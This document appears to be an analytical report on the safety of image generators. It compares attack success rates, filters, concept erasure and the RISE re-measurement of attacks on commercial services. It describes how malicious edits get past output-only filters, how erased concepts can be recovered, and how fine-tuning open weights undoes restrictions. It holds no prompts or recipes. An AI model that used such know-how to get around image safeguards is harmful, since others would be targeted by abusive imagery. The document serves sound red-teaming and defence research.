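Editing was the least safe of the seven tasks for Gemini and, on average, for these three models. It was the safest task for Tar-7B, which was the worst at editing. Gemini refused more than a third of the requests but scored only slightly better on safety than Bagel, which refused none.

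The unified models that Leng and colleagues tested, including Janus-Pro and Bagel, rarely produced ruined pictures, so when they fail to draw something harmful, they more likely draw a clean picture that leaves out the harmful part. In the same study, the two Stable Diffusion models seemed perfectly safe when the researchers translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese. They produced no unsafe images because they couldn't follow the prompts. On average, 18.3% of Janus's images and 24.3% of those from another unified model, VILA-U, were unsafe.

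The choice of judge complicates the comparison between pictures and text. Uni-SafeBench repeated part of the evaluation with a much larger version of the judge, Qwen3-VL 235B. The table shows the share of outputs that each judge rated contextually unsafe, with the smaller judge first.

| Model | Typed text requests | Picture requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 46.3% / 49.0% | 20.7% / 39.9% |
| Janus-Pro | 33.8% / 36.8% | 19.4% / 40.4% |
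| Tar-7B | 25.7% / 21.0% | 20.4% / 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.8% / 1.4% | 19.1% / 43.2% |

The larger judge rated about twice as many pictures unsafe but hardly changed the results for text. It found Janus-Pro and Tar-7B less safe with pictures than with text, while the smaller judge found them safer with pictures. The researchers conclude that the main trends hold under both judges, but this comparison does not.

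The smaller judge is probably closer to human opinion here. It agreed with human raters on 92.3% of the generated pictures they checked, but with the larger judge on only 71% to 75%. If the samples were similar, the larger judge disagreed with the raters on at least 17% of the pictures.

### Judging an edit without its request

The judge and the human raters agreed less often about edited images when they couldn't see the request. They agreed on 93.0% of these images with the request in view, but only 79.9% when they saw just the finished image. For images generated from scratch, hiding the request made almost no difference (92.3% with it and 92.8% without).

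The raters themselves found edited images hard to judge without seeing the request. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.63 for these images, compared with 0.74 for all outputs judged without the request. A malicious edit may change only a small detail, which can't be identified from the edited image alone.

An output filter that sees only the finished image faces the same task, and the published rates give an estimate of how much it would miss. Subtracting the outputs that are safe on both measures and those that are intrinsically unsafe leaves the ones that only the contextual measure catches. For Gemini's edits, that is 1 − 0.524 − 0.205, or 27.1% of all requests. Since 45.4% of requests produced a contextually unsafe result, about 60% of those results looked harmless without the request.

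| Model | Typed text requests | Picture requests | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 13% | 38% | 56% |
| Tar-7B | 39% | 40% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | too few to compare | 32% | 60% |

(Each cell gives the share of contextually unsafe outputs that the judge considered harmless when it saw the output alone.)

A commercial filter may spot harmful images better than an 8-billion-parameter judge. But a more accurate image classifier won't help much where people can't tell from the edited image alone whether the edit is harmful. In those cases, the filter also needs the original picture and the instruction.

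A filter that relies on the instruction alone has the opposite weakness. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* found this in the same Gemini model and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. The models refused 87.1% and 81.6% of edits with openly harmful instructions, and these rates were almost the same whether or not the picture was safe. When the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of edits to unsafe pictures. Whether they should refuse those edits is debatable, since the harmful content already exists and the edit may add nothing to it.

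Gemini's 87.1% is far above the 35.8% of malicious edits that it refused in Uni-SafeBench. The wording of the instructions may explain much of the difference. The harmful instructions in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* are general and state their aim directly. Those in Uni-SafeBench describe a specific change to a given picture, in words that may look innocent by themselves.

Sexual content was the main exception, where the picture did affect what the models allowed. Across all types of instruction, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to the safe pictures in that category and 24.4% of edits to the unsafe ones. OpenAI's model allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. In the hate category, however, OpenAI's model allowed 65.9% of edits to safe pictures and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones. Developers have had nudity classifiers for years, and nudity is usually visible in the picture, but whether a picture is hateful often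 depends on its context.

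## Why stand-alone text-to-image models are weakly aligned

A stand-alone text-to-image model cannot decline a request, so its safety depends on how badly it draws prohibited things and on the filters around it. Both protections leave gaps, and anyone who downloads the model can remove the filters and retrain it. In a 2026 study of five open models with their filters switched off, between 34.5% and 89.2% of harmful prompts produced the intended kind of harmful picture, depending on the category.

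### How the model learns to draw

Stable Diffusion, the best-known early open model, follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture. A text encoder converts the caption into numbers. A denoising network uses those numbers to generate a new latent.

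To train the network, the developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it and adds random noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption, and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²]

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the latent with noise at level t, τ(y) is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. If two of the noise values are 0.5 and −1.0 and the network predicts 0.3 and −0.8, each adds 0.04 to the error.

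The caption makes the prediction easier, because a noisy picture is easier to clean up if you know it shows a dog. The network learns to use the caption through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the picture draw on the most relevant words. When the trained model generates a new picture from noise, the user's prompt takes the caption's place.

Many newer open models use a related method called a flow model, which learns the direction that leads from noise to a picture instead of the noise itself. The correct answer during training still depends only on the picture and the noise. Black Forest Labs, a German company whose team had worked on Stable Diffusion, describes its FLUX.2 [dev] model as a "rectified flow transformer" in *FLUX.2 dev NVFP4*.

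### Why it cannot decline

This loss does not depend on whether a picture is harmful. A gory photograph with an accurate caption trains the network to draw gore, just as a photograph of a dog trains it to draw dogs. The network always produces a full grid of numbers, which the decoder turns into a picture, so the model has no output that represents a refusal.

A language model's first round of training is similar, in that it rewards the model for predicting the next word of existing text, harmful or not. But a refusal is also a sequence of words, so the developer can later train the model to write one. The closest an image model can come to refusing is to draw something harmless, which the user may be unable to tell apart from a misunderstanding. Alignment therefore depends on the form of the output and the amount of later safety training, as well as on the initial training objective.

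ChatGPT can refuse a picture request because its chat model reads the request first. Including a language model does not guarantee refusals, however. Spacelike AI's *FLUX.2 [dev]* describes an image model that uses a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model as its text encoder. The encoder supplies numbers to the image network and doesn't write a reply, so any refusals it has learned go unused. The open unified models in Uni-SafeBench never refused a picture request either.

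Leng and colleagues found that better understanding of the prompt can even make harmful pictures more likely. On a set of long, detailed unsafe prompts, an average of 28.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61.3% from the unified model Janus-Pro.

### Eight open models on the same prompts

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested eight open models on about 6,400 prompts in 14 categories, including pornography, weapons, drugs, company logos and political figures. Each model generated two images per prompt. A prompt counted as a successful attack if a judge model, given a description of the risky content, found that content in at least one of the two images. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 77.4% for PixArt to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.

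The researchers conclude that more capable models are riskier, but part of this result comes from how they chose the prompts. They first tried them on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those that didn't produce the intended content, which partly explains the high ASRs of these two models. HiDream was not used to select prompts and still had an ASR of 90.3%, compared with 79.0% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even that comparison makes the older model look somewhat safer than it is, because the selection kept prompts that recent models could follow.

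The averages also combine very different harms. A copyrighted cartoon character counts as much as a bloody corpse, though the first is mainly a legal problem. PixArt had an ASR of 20.8% for explicit pornography but 92.8% for weapons and conflict. The researchers infer from PixArt's pictures that its developers had suppressed explicit content and done little about other harms.

### Removing pictures from the training data

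A developer can try to prevent a model from learning to draw something by leaving it out of the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion did not do this at first. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains that they used more than 2.3 billion captioned images from LAION, a web collection whose creators had labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in.

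Stable Diffusion's output reflected its training data. Schramowski and colleagues gave the model an ambiguous two-word prompt about bodies, changing only the country, for 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures contained nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. Of the 100 training images closest to the Japanese version of the prompt, 90% were explicit. Refusing harmful requests would not have prevented the nudity, because the prompt did not request anything harmful.

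The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed training images that a classifier rated very likely to be sexual, but other researchers found that the model could still produce explicit pictures. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that it removes several kinds of nude and pornographic images, along with known child abuse images, and then fine-tunes its models for safety.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) examines a broader form of filtering recommended by child-safety organisations, in which developers remove all pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Removing only known abuse images is not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately.

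The researchers tested more than 20 automated ways to find pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions in the largest datasets. They then trained models on filtered data and measured how easily the models produced a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this harder, but at most 12 prompts were enough to produce the image with high probability. Further training on pictures of children largely removed the remaining protection, and they found that such training could restore a concept even after perfect filtering.

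The filtered models also became worse at drawing playgrounds and young women. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to models that people can download. The stand-in may be easier or harder to produce than the real target, so the figure of 12 prompts is rough, but the 94% detection rate doesn't depend on the stand-in.

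More drastic filtering of the training data can prevent unwanted images when the prompts are ordinary. In an earlier experiment, other researchers trained a model without any pictures of people, and it could not draw people. Few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

### Checking the prompt and steering the drawing

Other methods leave the model unchanged and act when someone uses it. The simplest prompt filter blocks prompts that contain listed words, so it misses synonyms. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the encoded prompt with the encodings of banned concepts and blocks it if its distance from any of them falls below a threshold. The filter can therefore detect a banned concept expressed in different words, and an operator can ban new concepts without retraining it.

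*T2I-RiskyPrompt* did not test Latent Guard, but it compares two other prompt filters with two classifiers that check the finished picture:

| Filter around Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% |
| Image classifier for other inappropriate content | 51.0% |
| All four | 8.9% |

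Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk is easier to detect in a prompt than in a picture. However, their test made detection in prompts unusually easy, because they had rewritten the prompts to make the harmful meaning clear and compiled the keyword list for this dataset. The results also don't measure over-refusal, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have had an attack success rate of 0%. Prompts designed to evade the filters raised the success rates, and some got past even all four filters combined.

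The image classifiers did badly on average because each covers only some harms. The classifier for sexual content cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.6% to 17.2% for explicit pornography, but only from 84.6% to 81.6% for weapons and conflict.

Steering acts between these two checks, while the model is drawing. At each step, the software normally runs the network once with the prompt p and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

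ε̃ = ε(z) + s[ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

A larger s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced, adds a third prediction for S, a written description of unsafe content:

ε̄ = ε(z) + s[ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ[ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

The weight μ varies across the latent. *SP-Guard* (2025) explains that the method strengthens safety guidance when the drawing is heading towards an unsafe concept and otherwise switches it off. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the network predicts 0 without a prompt, 0.6 with the user's prompt and 0.8 with the unsafe description. If s is 10, ordinary guidance gives 10 × 0.6 = 6. With μ at 1, safety guidance gives 10 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −2, so this part of the drawing moves in the opposite direction.

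The strength of safety guidance is hard to set. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that weak guidance fails to remove the unsafe content, while strong guidance also suppresses harmless features and damages the image. Guidance doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still generate the unsafe content when someone runs it without the guidance.

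### Changing the weights

Concept erasure is meant to make the model itself unable to draw a chosen concept. Some methods edit only the cross-attention layers, so that a word such as "cat" no longer produces a picture of a cat. Others retrain more of the network. In preference training, the developer takes pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless, and trains the model to favour the harmless one. This is the closest equivalent to the way developers train chat models to refuse, but the model still produces a picture instead of a refusal.

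Zhang and colleagues tested these approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the attack success rate for four kinds of harm. The last column shows how well the images match their prompts, where higher scores are better.

| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal activity | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 30.97 |
| Steering (Safe Latent Diffusion) | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 29.99 |
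| Erasure (UCE) | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 29.65 |
| Erasure (MACE) | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 25.08 |
| Erasure (TRCE) | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 30.48 |
| Preference training (SafetyDPO) | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 30.00 |

TRCE nearly eliminated pornography with little loss of quality, but left much of the illegal activity. MACE was the most effective against the other three harms, but its pictures matched their prompts least well. Preference training helped against all four harms, but still let through almost half of the pornographic prompts. These results all come from one old model, so newer models might respond differently.

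They also don't show whether the model has lost the concept or merely stopped producing it in response to ordinary prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls these possibilities destruction and avoidance. The researchers erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used classifiers to check whether the concepts returned. In one test, a program searched for an input that would bring the erased concept back. In another, the edited model finished a picture that the original model had begun.

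| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

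(The first three columns show how often the erased concept appeared, so lower is better. The last shows how often the model could still draw other things, so higher is better.)

All seven methods appear to work with an ordinary prompt, but their results differ clearly on the other two tests. The methods that best resisted recovery of the concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The picture-finishing test is the less convincing of the two because the original model's unfinished picture may already contain traces of the concept.

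In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified which of a model's internal signals for a concept had weakened after erasure. They then added these signals back at their original strength while the edited model was generating an image. Across the erasure methods they tested, bicycles returned in 81% to 100% of cases and nudity in 48% to 77%. Pikachu returned in at most 25% of cases, and Monet's style never returned. Adding random signals of the same size usually had little effect.

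This shows that the edited models could still respond to signals for many objects and for nudity. It doesn't prove that they had kept the concepts, because the added signals came from the original model and may have supplied the missing information, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The method is also more a diagnostic test than a practical threat, since anyone who has the original model can use that instead.

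*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that some erasure methods depend on the prompts the developer used, so related wording can bring a concept back. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that erasure worked well against text prompts but largely failed when the concept reached the model in other forms.

### Why open weights matter

Creţu and colleagues offer a way to compare open and closed models by estimating the time an attacker needs as t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time to retrain the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of tries needed for a likely success. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't offer retraining, an attacker can only keep trying, so the company needs to make Q very large. It can also block requests and suspend accounts.

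If the weights are downloadable, the attacker can retrain the model and lower Q again. A defence then has to make retraining take almost as long as building a model from scratch, but with existing defences it takes far less time.

Filters offer even less protection, because they are separate software and the model can run without them. Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that withheld inappropriate pictures, but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that was apparently running the model without it. Companies that release open models often leave filtering to their users. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, the documentation for a small FLUX.2 model, advises users to add content filters and abuse monitoring.

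Retraining is also one of the main attractions of open models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open model in October 2026 with a base version for fine-tuning. People fine-tune such models for many legitimate purposes, such as teaching them a house style, but fine-tuning can also undo restrictions.

Open chat models have this problem too, but they keep their learned refusals unless someone retrains them. A downloaded image model has no learned refusals, and its only built-in protection is that there are some things it can't draw or tends not to draw.

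### Five open models with their filters off

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, measured how much protection that provides. They tested Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and two community fine-tunes that their distributors advertise as able to produce explicit content. They used a language model to turn captions of news photographs into openly harmful prompts in five categories, with the original captions as a control.

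Eight people, all of Greek cultural background, rated 1,500 pictures, and each picture received at least four ratings. A picture counted as harmful if its average rating was "mild" or worse. The last column of the table leaves out the mild cases.

| Category | Mild or worse | Moderate or extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% |
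| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% |

The threshold makes little difference for gore but a large one for hate speech. The low figure for self-harm is somewhat misleading, because 71.9% of the pictures from those prompts were violent. More than 96% of the pictures from the original captions were safe in every category.

The models differed widely. Each figure below comes from only 50 pictures, so small differences mean little.

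| Category | SDXL | Fine-tune of SDXL | Fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 74% | 96% | 84% | 98% | 94% |
| Sexual content | 32% | 50% | 54% | 36% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 28% | 36% | 32% | 70% | 62% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 34% | 40% | 46% | 66% | 36% |
| Self-harm | 22% | 28% | 4% | 58% | 60% |

The researchers say that the community fine-tunes were particularly prone to sexual content, but FLUX.1-dev had the highest rate. A more informative comparison is between SDXL and its own fine-tune, which produced more harmful pictures in all five categories. On the full set of sexual prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 32.6% of the fine-tune's pictures and 10.6% of SDXL's.

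A model that often produces harmful pictures doesn't necessarily produce ones that could deceive anyone. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the highest rates for gore, hate speech and stereotypes, but raters considered only 1.7% of its harmful pictures clearly realistic, compared with 30.9% for FLUX.1-dev.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues did not run a matched test of text output, but they tried five open language models for writing the harmful prompts, which allows a limited comparison. One complied readily, while text from another, Phi-4, scored almost zero for toxicity, which they attribute to frequent refusals.

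They also tested three moderation tools on the harmful pictures. The table shows the share each tool flagged at its standard threshold.

| Category | Google's ShieldGemma | OpenAI's Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore and other violence | 37.2% | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Sexual content | 20.1% | 30.4% | 70.7% |
| Self-harm | 58.5% | 14.9% | 64.9% |
| Hate speech | 56.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
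| Harmful stereotypes | 31.7% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

Some of these misses happen because the threshold for flagging a picture is high. OpenAI's tool was right about 98.2% of the pictures it flagged as sexual, and it scored a random sexual picture higher than a random non-sexual one 92% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore catch many more sexual pictures, but it would also block more harmless ones.

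Changing the threshold would not help with stereotypes, because all three tools ranked the pictures no better than chance. ShieldGemma and OpenAI's tool have no specific category for stereotypes or hate speech. The human raters also agreed less about these two categories than about sex, violence and self-harm. A prompt filter might do better, since the harmful intent was explicit in the prompts, but anyone running the model at home can leave out the filter too.

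## How hard commercial image generators are to get past: the RISE re-measurement

Commercial image services run their filters on their own servers, where users can't switch them off. In September 2026, researchers at the company White Circle reran several published attacks on such services with better checks on the results, and most of the reported successes disappeared. When each prompt was used to generate three pictures, their own automated attack got explicit nudity from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 with 13% of prompts, from Google's Nano Banana 2 with 9% and from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 with 3%. Some other kinds of harmful picture were much easier to get.

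### The protection on the three services

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three services combine a prompt filter, an output filter and an image model trained to avoid prohibited content. Companies change these layers often and disclose little about them. DALL·E 3 (2023) also uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image, partly to remove harmful content. GPT-Image-2 offers programmers two moderation settings, and the main tests used the default, which is much stricter than the other.

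OpenAI's own *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product built on GPT-Image-2, reports that 22.0% of the pictures generated from its deliberately provocative prompts broke the rules before filtering. A grader model identified the violations by consensus over ten judgements.

The filters work well together because they mostly miss different pictures. The prompt filter missed 156 of the 685 violating pictures, and the picture filter caught 129 of those, or 83%, close to the 87% it caught overall. The other 27 got past both filters, compared with about 20 expected if the filters' mistakes were unrelated. The mistakes were also almost unrelated in the mode that reasons before it draws, where 12.5% of the violating pictures got past both filters, compared with an expected 12.0%.

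These figures come from a fixed set of prompts, so the filters may do worse against an attacker who keeps searching for requests that both miss.

OpenAI added a check to Images 2.5, released in September 2026, that examines uploaded pictures and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. The editing results in *UniSAFE* and Uni-SafeBench show the need for this kind of check, but OpenAI doesn't report how much it catches.

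### Why automatic judges get the rate wrong

Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 pictures themselves, most of them from attacks on commercial services. They sorted the pictures into three groups: no violation or a weak one, borderline, and explicit. They counted only explicit pictures as successful attacks, a much stricter standard than Appen's.

They then tested the judges that earlier studies had relied on. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags. The table covers 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, 53 of which human labelers marked as explicit nudity. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

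| Judge | Precision | Recall | Violations found | Other pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 4 | 2 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 42 | about 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 37 | about 18 |

NudeNet, a nudity detector, missed almost all the violations. InternVL2, a vision-language model, found most of them but also flagged more than half of the other pictures. Gemini did better partly because the team gave it detailed written criteria, which they revised after studying its early mistakes.

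Precision and recall determine how far a judge distorts the attack success rate (ASR). The violations that a judge correctly flags make up (true rate × recall) of all pictures. They also make up (measured rate × precision), so:

measured rate = true rate × recall / precision

On pictures from Nano Banana 2, InternVL2 had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.29, so a true rate of 5% would appear as about 16% (5% × 0.95 / 0.29). With the DALL·E 3 figures, a true rate of 5% would appear as 11% with InternVL2 as the judge and 0.6% with NudeNet.

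This calculation assumes that precision stays the same across sets of pictures, but it usually varies. About a quarter of the labelled Nano Banana 2 pictures were violations (22 of 87), and InternVL2 must have wrongly flagged about 51 of the other 65, or 78%. If it made false alarms that often when only 5% of pictures were violations, it would report a violation rate of 79%. It would probably do better on ordinary pictures, because a sample taken from attacks is likely to contain many near misses. The 16% therefore illustrates the problem, but the same ratio would not reliably correct other studies.

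A bad judge does more damage when an attack program uses it for feedback, since the program can learn to produce pictures that the judge wrongly flags. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used NudeNet this way, the program's score rose, but its pictures didn't break the rules more often. Some stronger models make poor judges because their own guardrails stop them from scoring the pictures. GPT-4.1 declined to score about 40% of one set of sexual pictures.

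The human labels have limits too. The labellers belonged to the research team and worked without detailed rubrics. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, suicide and hate. Both ranges are below Uni-SafeBench's 0.63 for edited images judged without the request, though Uni-SafeBench used a related measure, Cohen's kappa.

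### The earlier attacks, measured again

The papers on two automated attacks, RPG-RT and FGPI, had reported success rates of 31.3% and 85.7% against DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran RPG-RT on the same model, the attack succeeded for 17 of 33 starting prompts (52%) as judged by NudeNet. Gemini, using its written criteria, flagged violations in 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%).

The rate did fall, but comparing those two percentages overstates the drop, because the 52% is a share of prompts and the other figure is a share of pictures. If the three violations came from three different starting prompts, the rate to compare with 52% is 3 of 33 prompts, or 9%.

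FGPI's creators have not released usable code, so the RISE team built its own version. They report results for it on an open model with a lenient filter, where it succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts under the original kind of judge but 5 of 75 under theirs. This casts doubt on the original kind of judge but doesn't directly test the 85.7% success rate reported for DALL·E 3.

Three other published attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on older open models and never on DALL·E 3. The judges that came with the attacks also recorded 0% on DALL·E 3, so a bad judge can't explain these failures. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses that the attacks once exploited, as Kharlapenko and colleagues say often happens. The re-created attacks may also have been weaker than the originals, since for two of them the team had to replace a language model that now refuses the task. The difference between the old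 and new success rates therefore reflects better measurement as well as changes in the services and the attacks, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the paper.

### What the new attack achieved

White Circle's own program, RISE, searches automatically for prompts that produce prohibited pictures and then concentrates on the approaches that have worked best. For the nudity tests, it could request 2,500 pictures from each service while searching and another 1,500 afterwards. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its three pictures was a violation.

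| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The rates in the nudity row were measured after the search and count violations that people confirmed. During the search, the rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 1.5%. A fourth service, Leonardo.ai, had a rate of 40.1% during the search, so a commercial product's filters don't guarantee strong protection.

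If each picture independently has the same probability p of being a violation, DALL·E 3's 13% rate per prompt means that 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.13, so p is about 4.5%. The same calculation gives about 3.3% per picture for Nano Banana 2 and 1.1% for GPT-Image-2. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of roughly 20, 30 and 90 pictures respectively to get one violation, in addition to the thousands already generated during the search.

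The true rates per picture are probably somewhat higher, because pictures from the same prompt are likely to succeed or fail together. If every successful prompt on DALL·E 3 had produced three violations, the rate per picture would also be 13%. Human reviewers also seem to have checked only the pictures Gemini flagged, and Gemini missed 30% of the violations in the labelled DALL·E 3 sample. But each figure comes from no more than about 500 prompts, so chance alone could move the 13.3% by three points in either direction.

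The abstract's figure of "up to 13%" covers only nudity, which the researchers chose for their main comparison because all the services prohibit it and people agree about it more often. The rates for other harms are less certain, and some are much higher. Each is the judge's rate multiplied by its precision on a labelled sample, except for self-injury on DALL·E 3, which people checked in full. For self-injury on Nano Banana 2, that is 50.5% × 0.93, or 47.0%. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the violations that the judge missed.

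The estimates for hate and suicide on the two newer services are the least reliable, because one person labelled only 30 flagged pictures for each. With so few pictures, the 31.0% rate for hate on GPT-Image-2 could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. Even 22% is several times the rate for nudity on the same service.

### Changing only the filter

To study filters under controlled conditions, Kharlapenko and colleagues built a small image service from an open model, FLUX.2 klein, and OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool scores each picture for sexual content from 0 to 1, and the service withholds any picture that scores above a chosen threshold. The team compared a lenient threshold of 0.85 with a strict one of 0.05, without changing the image model.

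They trained two of the earlier attack programs on the lenient version, using their better judge for feedback. Against that version, 13.0% of one program's pictures and 8.3% of the other's were violations. Against the strict version, both rates fell to 0%. Training the programs on the strict version didn't help, because there were almost no successes to learn from. While collecting examples for one program, the team got 51 violating pictures in 1,444 attempts against the lenient version (3.5%) and 3 in 1,550 against the strict one (0.2%).

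For one of the programs, a result of 0% means no violations in about 375 pictures. That is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%, so it doesn't show that the strict filter is impossible to get past. According to the Gemini judge, RISE succeeded with about 4.75% of its prompts at the strict threshold, or about 1.6% per picture.

Since the image model stayed the same, its training can't explain the fall. In this service, the filter provided most of the protection. A commercial service may depend less on its filters, because its developer has also trained the model. OpenAI's results for Images 2.0, published in September as a baseline for Images 2.5, suggest that the balance depends on the harm:

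| Prompts meant to produce | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Violation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence or gore | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.2% | 22.3% | 1.51% |

As with Images 2.5, the filters provided nearly all the protection against sexual content, while for the other harms the model usually drew an acceptable image.

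In OpenAI's test, hateful pictures got through less often than sexual ones, but White Circle's RISE got hateful pictures from GPT-Image-2 about nine times as often as nudity. The two companies may define hate differently, which is plausible given the low agreement among White Circle's labellers. The difference in method could also explain the result. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, and the model responded to most of them with harmless pictures, while RISE kept searching for prompts that produced harmful ones. Once RISE finds such a prompt, the picture filter has to recognise hate, and the moderation tools that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested did this much less reliably than they recognised sexual content.

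A threshold as strict as 0.05 probably also blocks many harmless pictures, though the experiment didn't measure this. The service withholds a picture even when the moderation tool rates it as very unlikely to be sexual.

The tests of Gemini as a judge give some idea of the trade-off. On 582 labelled pictures, 216 of them explicit, lowering Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised its recall from 84% to 94% but cut its precision from 70% to 58%. At the lower threshold, it caught about 22 more explicit pictures but also flagged about 70 more that people had not labelled explicit. Some of those were borderline, and a company might want to block them anyway.

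Violations are much rarer in ordinary requests than in a sample taken from attacks, so a company would probably have to block many more acceptable pictures for each extra violation it caught. People make 4 billion pictures with OpenAI's tools each week, and a lower threshold that wrongly blocked another 1% of them would block 40 million. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to set the threshold as low as they could.

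### Whether newer services are easier to get past

With the same attack program, RISE measured a nudity rate of 13.3% for DALL·E 3 and 3.3% for GPT-Image-2, which came out more than two years later. These OpenAI results point in the opposite direction from a claim reported in October by Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* ("Researchers crack nude-image blocks of OpenAI and Google"), that newer AI models were said to be even more vulnerable to requests for prohibited nude pictures.

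The newer model did worse on some other harms. The rate for graphic violence rose from 5.4% to 19.1% and the rate for self-injury from 0.9% to 11.2%, while the rates for hate and suicide changed little. The comparisons for violence and self-injury aren't quite fair, because the team used a different language model to write those prompts for DALL·E 3. But they switched after the usual model's prompts produced too few violations, so the switch is unlikely to have made DALL·E 3 look safer than it was.

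The paper can't show a trend for Google because it gives no success rate for the older Nano Banana Pro, although it includes that model's pictures in its tests of judges. The team also didn't test Images 2.5, for which OpenAI reports slightly better results than for Images 2.0. In OpenAI's test, sexual violations reached the user with 2.07% of the prompts on Images 2.0, and with 1.04% and 0.52% on the two newer models. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean four, two and one pictures. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, so its test neither confirms that the newer models are safer nor rules out that they are weaker against a determined attacker.

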